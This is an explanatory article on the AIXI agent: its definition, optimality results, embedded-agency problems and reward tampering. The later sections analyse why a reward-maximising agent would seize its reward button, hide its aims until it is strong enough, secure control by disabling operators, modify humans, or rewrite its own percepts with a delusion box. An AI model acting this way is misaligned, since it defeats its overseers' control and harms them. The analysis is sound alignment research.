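# Extending AIXI to embedded agents: the reward channel and utility functions over environments

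## What is AIXI, and what does it maximise?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that, in every situation, chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to answer how an agent should act in a world it knows nothing about in advance, if it had unlimited computing power. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation exactly. But theorists can use it to define "the most capable reward-seeking agent" precisely and prove things about such an agent.

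Two features of AIXI's definition, both visible in the formula, cause problems when we ask what such an agent would do in the physical world. First, AIXI acts on its environment from outside, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. Second, its only goal is to maximise a number, the reward, which in practice would reach the agent through a physical channel that the agent could interfere with.

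### Actions, percepts and rewards

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At each time step the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In an example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), a chess-playing agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

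The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Standard reinforcement learning usually assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant to the future, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys the theory that drops these assumptions. In this theory, the agent may be unable to observe most of what happens in its environment, and one early mistake may permanently reduce the rewards it can get.

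In the 2003 text, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines (idealised computers) joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read, which leaves no place for the agent inside its own environment. The two machines are symmetrical except for the reward. Hutter singles out the reward because, he says, humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they will want to dictate what counts as good.

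### Programs, weights and a choice

If the agent knew its environment, and there were finitely many actions, percepts and time steps, it could in principle check every policy and keep the one with the largest total reward. AIXI is designed for an agent that does not know its environment.

AIXI's hypotheses about the environment are programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce percepts. Any computable environment corresponds to some program or mixture of programs. Chance needs no separate treatment, since a noisy environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones.

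The agent then needs a starting weight for each program. On a fixed universal Turing machine, which can run every program, a program of length $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This is the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. It favours simple hypotheses without ruling out complicated ones. The agent learns by discarding every program whose output differs from what it received, and the rest keep their weights. Aslanides and colleagues state the corresponding rule for hypotheses that give probabilities instead of definite percepts. The agent multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the percept that arrived, then divides by the probability the whole mixture gave that percept.

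What remains is the choice of action. For each option, the agent works out the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, averaged over the surviving programs by weight, on the assumption that it will also choose optimally at every later step. It takes the option with the highest total. Hutter writes the whole of this in one line, for an agent that lives for $m$ steps and has reached step $k$:

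$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, with the time step as subscript. $U$ is the universal machine, $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The sum on the far right adds the weights of all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$. Steps 1 to $k-1$ of that sequence have already happened, and steps $k$ to $m$ are one possible future. The square bracket is the total reward in that future. Each $\sum_{o r}$ runs over the possible percepts at one step, each $\max$ gives the value of the best action at one step, and the $\arg\max$ at the front gives the best action itself.

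The maxima and sums alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. The agent picks $a_{k+1}$ after receiving $o_k r_k$, so its choice can depend on them. The formula does not divide by the total weight of the surviving programs, because that weight is the same for every action and dividing by it would not change which one the agent chooses.

### A small case by hand

Suppose only two programs exist, A and B. The agent lives for two steps and can press a left or a right button. It observes only the reward.

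| Program | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 1 |

The weights sum to 3/8, so A starts with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. An agent that acts for only one step would press left, because that gives a certain reward of 0.4, while the alternative gives an expected reward of 0.33.

With two steps the calculation changes. If the agent presses left first, it receives 0.4 whichever program is the true one. Neither drops out, the odds stay as they were, and left is again the better button, for a total of 0.8. If it presses right first, there are two cases. With probability 2/3 the reward is 0. Program B would have paid 1, so B drops out, the agent presses left and ends with 0.4. With probability 1/3 the reward is 1, A drops out, and the agent presses right again and ends with 2. The expected total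 is 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 2, or about 0.93. AIXI presses right. (In the undivided weights of the formula, the comparison is 0.35 against 0.30.)

The agent thus gives up some expected reward now to find out which world it is in, although the formula contains no bonus for curiosity. The information is valuable only because the second maximum follows the first percept, so the agent can use that percept to choose its second action.

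If program B is one bit longer, its weight falls to 1/16 and its probability to 1/5. The expected reward from pressing right first is then only 4/5 × 0.4 + 1/5 × 2 = 0.72, so the agent presses left twice and never learns whether the right button would have given a reward. A program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it, much as a text's length depends on its language, so in this toy case the choice of machine determines whether the agent learns what the right button does.

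### How far a computer could get

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to its value, without ever revealing how close they are. The total weight that the universal prior gives to a sequence of percepts is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight when its output matches the sequence. These weights form a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities may total less than one, because some programs print a few percepts and then never print another. The shortfall can be interpreted as the chance that the world ends or that the agent dies. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, remark that the choice of interpretation makes no difference.

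Limit computability is a weaker property, in which a program makes successive guesses that may go up or down and converge on the right answer, but never signals that it has arrived. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that AIXI is not limit-computable in general, although Hutter's 2012 overview describes it as such. One obstacle is ties, because deciding that two actions have exactly equal value is harder than estimating both values closely. The other is the original definition for an infinite life, which counts only rewards in futures that go on for ever. An agent using that definition would choose a tiny reward followed by an eternity without reward over a reward of 1 after which the world ends. Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable version by repairing the definition and allowing slightly suboptimal actions.

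AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine is used to define it. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. A second program could then run the first as a subroutine, give reward 0 for as long as the agent acts as the subroutine predicts, and give reward 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This second program would be one of AIXI's hypotheses. In that environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from acting as predicted, while its expected reward from deviating would still be at least the fixed prior weight of that hypothesis. AIXI would therefore have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the first program computes its actions.

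In 2003 Hutter defined an approximation of AIXI restricted to programs of length $l$ and computing time $t$ per step, but it needs time of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, which is far too slow to be practical. A later and much cruder approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI earns the highest average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though no agent could earn the most in every environment. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this weighted average as a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the top score by definition.

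The guarantee depends on the prior. For pure prediction this hardly matters, because changing the universal machine adds at most a constant number of wrong predictions, so theorists have often treated the choice as a technicality. Leike and Hutter showed that no such result carries over to an agent that acts. For any computable policy, however bad, they construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which puts nearly all its weight on one environment. This environment behaves like an ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. While AIXI follows the policy, its percepts are the same as they would be under the ordinary mixture, so it never gets evidence against this environment. It therefore keeps following the policy unless the policy's expected future reward falls below a threshold, which the designer of the prior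 can make as small as desired. In a task that rewards correctly predicted bits, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

An AIXI built on one universal machine can therefore score close to the bottom of the intelligence scale defined by another, and a policy of doing nothing scores close to the top of the scale defined by a suitable machine. Every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not distinguish it from other policies. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment in which, from the first point where they act differently, the policy receives a reward of 1 forever and the rival receives 0.

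Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, had already proved that, for AIXI with an infinite horizon and any fixed prior, even a long life need not correct the errors in that prior. The agent learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, but it may never learn what other behaviour would have brought, because at some point it no longer expects further experiments to gain more reward than they lose, as with the right button above. However, its behaviour does converge to the optimum if its hypotheses are limited to worlds in which it can recover from every mistake and it looks further and further ahead.

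Variants of AIXI that explore more do approach optimal reward on average over time in the general case. Some experiment whenever they expect to gain enough information, while others pick one hypothesis at random and act on it for a while. But this standard compares the agent with the best it could still achieve from its current situation, so an agent can meet it even after entering an inescapable trap. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) points out that to be sure of learning the best policy, an agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those it cannot recover from. AIXI itself may avoid such traps or enter them, depending on its prior.

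### Where the theory stands

These results have changed AIXI's standing, but researchers still use it. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a 500-page textbook on the theory, and Google DeepMind still calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" in its summary of the book. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, place AIXI at the top of a scale. Human-level AI is low on that scale, systems that outperform large groups of human experts are higher, and AIXI is the limit that real systems could approach but never reach. They concede that modern AI has developed largely without help from this theory.

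Until recently, every agent with a proof of optimality in this general setting built models of its environment, as AIXI does. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that instead directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, given the history. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except on a small fraction of steps, when it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's shortfall from the best attainable reward eventually stays below any margin chosen in advance. No policy without randomness, including AIXI's, can achieve this for margins under a quarter of the reward range. The proof assumes that AIQI's predictors include the correct one for its own behaviour, a self-referential condition that takes special machinery to meet. AIQI can also fail to learn a good policy from a history that some other policy produced, in cases where AIXI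 would succeed.

AIQI and AIXI still share the same narrow goal, which is to maximise the reward they receive. In the standard definition, the square bracket holds $r_k + \cdots + r_m$, the rewards the agent receives, and no state of the world appears in it. A program $q$ in AIXI's formula may contain a planet with people on it and an operator who decides what reward to send, but the formula uses only what the program prints. Two programs that print the same percepts in response to the same actions are interchangeable for the agent, whatever else happens inside them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows the reward sum to be replaced with any utility function that meets a continuity condition. This function can drop rewards altogether, but it still scores histories.

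## Why does AIXI place itself outside the world?

AIXI's definition puts the agent outside the world it acts on, because none of the candidate programs for that world includes the process that chooses the actions. Theorists call this Cartesian separation, after Descartes's view that the mind is distinct from the material world. The agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. An embedded agent, by contrast, is a physical or computational part of the environment it acts on, as every person and computer is.

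*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of images. He can hold the whole of every game he might be playing in his head, and he only has to find out which one it is. He never needs to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game.

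Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it. The world may also contain copies of her. She is made of the same material as everything else, so her surroundings can damage her and she can rebuild herself. Demski and Garrabrant consider AIXI a good theory of agents like Alexei, and they want a similar understanding of agents like Emmy, which nobody has yet.

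### Three assumptions

Cartesian separation combines three assumptions that discussions of AIXI often treat as one. One is that the environment is a function from actions to percepts, and that nothing else passes between it and the agent. The environment cannot depend on the agent's source code or the heat of its processor, and it cannot corrupt the agent's memory. Two agents that perform the same actions therefore face the same environment, even if they work differently inside, so the theory can treat an agent as just a policy. The assumption also makes every comparison between actions well defined, because each program in AIXI's formula determines which percepts would follow any sequence of actions, including sequences that AIXI will never perform.

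An embedded agent has no such function. Its action is a fact about the world, and if the agent already knows which action it will take, it assigns every other action probability zero. The usual way to calculate the probability of a result given an action is to divide the probability of both together by the probability of the action. For an action the agent knows it will not take, this means dividing zero by zero.

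Reasoning by logical proof does not remove the difficulty, as Demski and Garrabrant show with a program that knows its own source code and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. The program spends a long time searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five brings more than the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it could prove the sentence "if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". It would find the proof and take the five, making the first half of the sentence true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if … then" statement counts as true when its "if" part is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it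 true, the system can prove the sentence itself. The proof therefore exists, and the program finds it and takes the five. AIXI cannot make this mistake, because its hypotheses treat its action as an input and imply nothing about which action it will choose.

AIXI's hypotheses also cannot contain AIXI, because they are programs and AIXI is not computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, trace this problem to AIXI's actions, which it selects by maximising instead of sampling from its own probability distribution. Its predictions alone would not cause this problem, because the weighted mixture that supplies them is lower semicomputable and AIXI's hypotheses include every lower semicomputable environment.

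Because AIXI is outside the world, it can consider every computable environment, so its hypotheses include the true one if that environment is computable. Proofs about AIXI's learning depend on this. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) use a standard bound on AIXI's prediction error in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Over an endless life, the expected sum of the squared differences between AIXI's predicted probabilities and the true ones is at most about 0.7 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If the world contains AIXI, no such program exists and the bound does not apply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the same happens if the world contains a second AIXI.

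AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI, has the same problem. It considers only programs within set limits on length and computing time, but it exceeds those limits itself and so cannot be one of its own hypotheses, as Bensinger (2014) notes in *The Problem with AIXI*.

The remaining assumption lies in the formula's alternating maxima. When AIXI plans, it fills in each of its later actions by taking a maximum, so it assumes that its future self will still exist and will still be maximising the same sum. The formula sums over possible percepts, but not over other ways the agent's later actions might come about. The assumption lets AIXI plan backwards from the last step, and it guarantees that the agent at the next step will do what the agent at this step expects. AIXI's willingness to experiment, as with the two buttons earlier, also depends on it. But the formula has no term for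 a future self with a damaged memory or a different program.

An agent design could drop one of these assumptions and keep others. For instance, reflective oracles put an agent and its hypotheses on the same level of computability, and a variant called joint AIXI predicts the agent's own actions together with its percepts.

### The anvil problem

Suppose somebody built AIXI, or a close approximation of it, as a machine in a laboratory and rewarded it for scientific discoveries. Would it drop an anvil on its own processor to see what happens? Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this the anvil problem.

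The case for "yes" starts from the function assumption. AIXI may predict in detail how an anvil will flatten a box of circuits, but that box doesn't choose AIXI's actions in any of its hypotheses, because the actions enter every program from outside. After the anvil lands, the formula still specifies a best action for the next step and the one after that. Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, argues that no observation could shake AIXI's confidence that its memories would survive. AIXI might even expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy robot body was destroyed.

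One possible repair is to let the hypotheses include programs that halt or print a special symbol for death. Bensinger replies that this would not help, because a program that reproduces the whole history and then switches to the death symbol needs extra code for the switch. Some shorter program will reproduce the same history without switching, and an agent that has never died has no evidence against the shorter program.

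Martin and colleagues show, however, that AIXI can represent its own death without modification. They define the probability that the agent dies at a given step as the amount by which AIXI's probabilities for the next percept fall short of 1. A policy acts in response to percepts, so the agent takes no action if no percept comes. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with reward 0.

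An arbitrary choice of scale then determines the agent's attitude to dying. Death is the worst outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best if all rewards are negative, in which case an agent that knew its environment would take a fatal action at the first opportunity. This is odd because in ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best.

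AIXI can represent death and still misjudge how likely it is. Suppose one environment carries a 10% risk of death at every step, and a second produces the same percepts without the risk. Each time the agent survives a step, the weight of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one falls by a tenth. If the two start with equal weights and the agent survives 30 steps, the risky hypothesis falls to about 4%, although the danger has not changed. Only the agent's death could favour the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the sequence of actions AIXI takes, its estimated probability of death tends to zero whatever the true risk. AIXI can still regard an untried action as fatal, because surviving by staying away from a cliff, for example, is no evidence that jumping is safe.

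The anvil problem is therefore about evidence. AIXI has hypotheses in which its percepts end, but it needs evidence that a blow to the computer running it would end them.

A trainer could try to give AIXI a reason to avoid the anvil. In Bensinger's dialogue, one character suggests lowering the reward as AIXI starts to lift it, since punishment after the blow would come too late. Bensinger raises two difficulties. First, small, brief punishments do not rule out a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and an agent that values information might jump to find out. Second, the agent may notice that the trainer's hand moves towards the punishment button before each punishment. It could correctly infer that the punishments will stop when the trainer leaves, and test this by going near the edge alone.

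### Hutter's reply and an agent with overridden actions

Cole Wyeth, who has discussed the problem with Hutter, reports that Hutter always insisted AIXI would not drop the anvil. Hutter argued that people believed for centuries that they had immaterial souls and mostly managed to stay alive. According to a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter also holds that an agent with a camera can watch its own hand write and read the result. From such observations, it will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps of the part that produces and stores its actions.

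The comparison with people is weaker than it seems. Other commenters on Bensinger's dialogue noted that pain warns humans of injury, and one parent wrote that only constant supervision had kept the children from being maimed or killed. Belief in a soul may be harmless for people because pain and parents protect them, but AIXI's definition includes neither. Engineers could add a pain signal to the reward, though this brings back the difficulties with training.

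AIXI's definition specifies what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not what it should do if something, such as an electrode in its processor, has made it perform an action it did not choose. Wyeth and Hutter eventually found that they had been making different assumptions about this second case.

One natural extension takes the recorded actions at face value and acts optimally from there. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who has watched a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. That person learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's choices. Similarly, this version of AIXI treats the unwanted action as just the action that occurred, so it learns nothing from the electrode about its own vulnerability and has no basis for inferring that an anvil would do something worse.

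Wyeth proposes a different extension, in which the agent ignores the record of its actions. It recalculates from its percepts what it would have chosen at every earlier step, and treats those choices as its actions. Suppose it chose to raise its left arm and the camera shows the right arm going up. Its hypotheses must now explain why choosing "left" was followed by a view of the right arm. A program in which current through a certain circuit swaps the arms can explain this, so it gains weight.

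Wyeth proves a theorem about this version. Let $f$ be a computable rule, possibly involving chance, that turns the chosen action into the performed one. Let $\mu$ be the environment, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment that results from making $f$ part of $\mu$. Write $\pi$ for AIXI's ordinary policy, $\pi'$ for the recalculating version and $f \circ \pi'$ for that version with its actions overridden by $f$. Then

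$$V_{\mu}^{f \circ \pi'} = V_{\mu_f}^{\pi}$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward of a policy in an environment. The agent with overridden actions does exactly as well as an ordinary AIXI whose environment contains the interference. Interference thus becomes one more feature of the world for AIXI to learn about.

On this basis, Wyeth argues that engineers could teach the agent to avoid anvils. Before giving it powerful limbs, they would let it study the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its processor. It would learn that physical events inside the processor change the effects of its choices. It would then see a crushed processor as permanent interference, perhaps with reward 0 forever, and would have good reason to prevent it.

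This part of the argument is informal and depends on a good physical approximation of AIXI and careful engineers. The agent might also learn too much and conclude that its choices have no effect, because the processor's physics produces its actions whether or not anyone interferes. Wyeth expects that it won't, because in normal operation the recalculated choice predicts the performed action with certainty, which a physical model of the processor could hardly do.

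This agent can discover that damage to the box spoils the effects of its choices, but it cannot consider the hypothesis that the box makes the choices. It learns about its place in the world only through disturbances to its performance, and perhaps could not learn it just from seeing that computers exist. Upgrades are even harder for it to understand. A real machine would only approximate the best choices, and more computing power would improve the approximation. The machine might come to treat its earlier, poorer choices as interference and seek more computing power to reduce that interference, but Wyeth was unable to prove this.

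### The Botworld scenario

An anvil destroys the agent's hardware. The function assumption fails more directly when the hardware stays intact and its contents affect what happens. Nate Soares of MIRI describes two such cases in *Failures of an embodied AIXI* (2014). The main one takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots run programs that other robots can inspect.

The game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. Rob's score is the value of the goods in the left cell at the end. Omega will drop its cargo at the third step, but only if Rob drops its own at the same step. Rob then has just enough time to pick up Omega's cargo and carry it back to the left cell. Because Omega cannot simulate Rob to check whether it will drop its cargo, Omega reads the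 first eight registers of Rob's computer and looks for one specific, simple program that will drop the cargo and do nothing else on that turn.

A short program written for this game gets the full reward. It has Rob move right, overwrite its registers with the required program, make the trade and return. But if Rob runs AIXItl, it never gets the $100, even if it plays the game repeatedly and keeps everything it has learned. AIXItl controls only the register that holds Rob's next move, but Omega reads the registers that hold Rob's program. Soares adds that a full AIXI would fail the same way in a version of Botworld that could run it.

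In his second game, Rob and Omega get 2 points each if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but finding out how takes a long computation, which heats up Rob's processor. Omega can detect the heat without inspecting Rob's code, and it refuses to cooperate with a hot opponent, which leaves both with 1 point. AIXItl runs through an enormous number of programs before every move and cannot choose to compute less, so it gets 1 point, whereas an agent that kept its processor cool would get 2.

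Several commenters blamed the robot's wiring. Any robot that runs AIXItl needs some component to translate its outputs into movements, and a different component could translate them into new programs for the robot. In one commenter's detailed version, AIXItl would run on a virtual machine, write a program for the robot to execute, and resume from a backup copy when that program finished. Such a robot can rewrite its registers, but AIXItl still does not know that the robot is running AIXItl, and an opponent could interfere with the backup.

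Soares replied that if the outputs can overwrite AIXItl itself, the machine might not follow AIXItl's equations after the first step, so the proofs that its predictions improve no longer apply. Other commenters noted that humans could not win these games either, since nobody can rewrite their own brain at will or stop it giving off heat. Soares answered that an ideal agent should still be able to win. He was arguing only that once AIXItl is part of the world, it can no longer be said to outperform every other agent with the same limits on length and time.

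Alex Mennen made a more damaging objection in the same comments. He argued that the short winning program does well because its author knew the rules of the game, and that Cartesian separation has little to do with its success. An agent that starts out ignorant and can overwrite its own code will very probably make itself useless before it learns to change that code safely. This applies to any learning agent, embedded or not. Soares's games therefore show that AIXItl is not the best possible agent inside a world, but they do not show that some other general learner would do better.

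Another commenter argued that AIXI can reason about changes to itself because its hypotheses include worlds where, from some moment on, its actions have no effect and a successor machine's actions are used instead. Mennen answered that such a successor must be computable, so it can never be AIXI, and that before the first change AIXI has no evidence of what would follow. A different participant had argued that AIXI would learn it was a robot, since some of its programs simulate a robot very similar to it, but withdrew the claim after tracing the signals. The formula supplies the robot's action at every step, so nothing that happens inside the simulated processor can determine what the robot does next, however accurate the simulation is.

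The claim that AIXI fails inside the world is easier to illustrate than to prove. When publishing the paper with Hutter, Wyeth (2025) wrote that a search had found no solid formal proof. Wyeth and Hutter's own results for joint AIXI are partly positive.

Despite Cartesian separation, AIXI can still model some of its own hardware. The camera, the motors and the reward wire all follow computable physics, so its hypotheses can describe them as accurately as anything else. Soares agreed in the comments that AIXI would use electromagnetic radiation to flip bits on its own input channel if that brought higher rewards.

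## Why would such an agent take over its own reward channel?

An agent that maximises reward has a reason to seize whatever produces the reward if it expects to earn more that way than by doing its job. Suppose an operator watches AIXI at work and presses a button when the work is good. Each press sends a reward of 1, and honest work earns an average of 0.6 a step. The agent could instead take the button from the operator. It would get no reward for the three steps this takes, but it could then press the button itself and collect 1 at every step.

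If $n$ steps remain, honest work yields a total reward of $0.6n$ and seizing the button yields $n - 3$. Seizing the button yields more when $0.4n > 3$, or $n > 7.5$. The agent therefore keeps working with seven steps left, for a total of 4.2 instead of 4, but seizes the button with eight steps left, for 5 instead of 4.8. With 1,000 steps left, seizing the button yields 997 and working yields 600.

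AIXI's formula compares sequences of actions by the rewards that follow, and some of those sequences end with the agent controlling the button. Any program that models the room correctly predicts a reward when the button is pressed, whoever presses it. The agent therefore doesn't need to resent the operator or want freedom to take over the button. Demski and Garrabrant describe how the programmers of such a system might hope to avoid writing down what they want. They would press the button whenever AIXI did something they liked, and AIXI would work out the rest. AIXI may well do so, but knowing what the operator wants is useful to AIXI only for getting rewards, and controlling the button is a better way to get them.

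The agent must also have a good enough chance of success. Suppose the attempt works with probability $p$, and that otherwise the operator switches the agent off for good. Seizing the button then gives more expected reward than honest work when $p(n-3) > 0.6n$. If $p$ is 0.8, this requires more than 12 remaining steps. If $p$ is 0.6 or less, the agent does not try, however many steps remain. An agent too weak to overpower or deceive its operator would therefore work honestly, and the operator might conclude that training had given it the right goal. If it later became strong enough, it would take the button without any change in what it was maximising.

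### Yudkowsky, Hutter and Dewey

According to a wiki entry by Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013), Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list in January 2005 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Two months earlier, in the message *Re: Structure of AI*, Yudkowsky (2004) had predicted that a real AIXI would commit suicide, adding, "If AIXI didn't commit suicide, it would kill you." The predicted suicide is the anvil problem. Yudkowsky did not explain why AIXI would otherwise kill, but one reason, from the button example, is that an operator who might take the button back threatens every later reward.

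In a 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers, and that where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI may hack into its reward feedback directly. But Hutter thought AIXI would probably not do this, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run, which is similar to the reason most people stay away from hard drugs.

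The comparison with drugs holds only if tampering endangers the agent. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) suggest in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* that people refuse drugs because they foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they now consider bad. AIXI's only motive is reward, so it has no other motives to protect. A real risk of destruction would lower $p$ in the calculation above, and AIXI would hold back if $p$ were low enough, as Hutter expected. But if it can tamper safely, it has no reason under the formula to refrain.

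Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, turned the argument into a general critique of reinforcement learning as a way to give powerful agents human goals. Dewey argues that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Operators can get an agent to pursue a human goal by rewarding it for doing so, but that goal is still only a means to the reward, and the agent will drop it when an easier or more reliable means turns up. Muehlhauser and Hibbard illustrate this with an agent that depends on human users for its rewards and tries to replace those users with a mechanism that delivers rewards more reliably.

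Rewarding the agent more carefully would not fix this, because an agent that seizes the button gets its reward whatever the rule is. A badly chosen reward causes a different failure. If designers want a robot to explore and reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, it may drive in circles. That robot still earns its reward by the designers' rule, which they could rewrite.

Dewey's argument also applies after the agent has seized the reward button, because a maximiser of expected reward can still gain by making its control more secure. Suppose 100 steps remain, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step while it holds the button, and the operator has a 1% chance per step of recovering the button for good. The agent can then expect a total reward of about 63. If it cut the risk to 0.1% per step, it could expect about 95. It could therefore gain by spending many steps on locks,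 backup power or disabling the operator. It would stop only when further protection would lose more reward than it saves.

The reward channel may also run through people's minds. In work published between 2001 and 2008, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed an AI that would learn to recognise long-term life satisfaction in humans and take this as its reward. Hibbard withdrew the idea in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), conceding that such an AI would modify humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He credited Hutter's book and Dewey's paper with the general point. In this design, the humans whose satisfaction the AI measures take the place of the button, and the AI can tamper with them too.

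### The delusion box

These arguments are informal. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalizes the opportunity to tamper as a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts just before receiving them.

They divide the environment into an inner environment, which contains everything the designers care about, and the box. Each action has two parts,

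$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t \rangle$$

where $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment and $d_t$ is a short program for the box. The inner environment responds with a percept $o^e_t$. The box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o$ stands for the whole percept, including any reward. At first the box passes every percept through unchanged. The agent does not start out knowing that its actions have two parts, and must discover this as it would anything else about its environment. The inner environment cannot read the program in the box, so the operator cannot see the forgery or react to it.

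The agents themselves are generalised versions of AIXI. After a history $h$ of length $|h|$, such an agent takes the action with the highest value, which Ring and Orseau define by two equations:

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t, |h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

The function $u$ gives each history a utility, $w$ determines how much each future step counts, and $\rho$ gives the agent's probabilities. AIXI is the special case in which $u$ is the latest reward and $\rho$ comes from the universal prior. Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the results hold for any $\rho$ that assigns probabilities to histories.

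The reward-seeking agent receives rewards between 0 and 1. If it programs the box to replace every reward with 1, it gets the maximum for as long as the box works. But it may be unsure whether the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $r$ the average reward it expects from honest behaviour if the box exists. Ring and Orseau compare the two policies by their average reward per step.

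An agent that tries to use the box gets 1 if the box exists. If it doesn't, the attempt might earn nothing, so the policy is worth at least $P$. An honest agent gets $r$ if the box exists. If there is no box, its reward cannot exceed 1, so honesty is worth at most $Pr + (1 - P)$. The agent is therefore certain to prefer the box once

$$P > Pr + (1 - P)$$

Moving the terms with $P$ to the left gives $P(2 - r) > 1$, or

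$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If honest behaviour yields an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 67%. If it yields 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A higher average reward for honest behaviour raises the threshold, but as long as $r$ is below 1, a sufficiently confident agent uses the box.

These thresholds are upper limits because the calculation favours honesty by assuming that trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing, and that honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum. If honest work earns $r$ in both kinds of world, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $r$, which means 50% instead of 67% in the first example. If a failed attempt also loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough. The figures also assume that no reward can exceed 1. In one grid world in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, tampering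 raises the reward to about $10^{16}$, and a remote chance of success would be enough for the agent to try for a reward that large.

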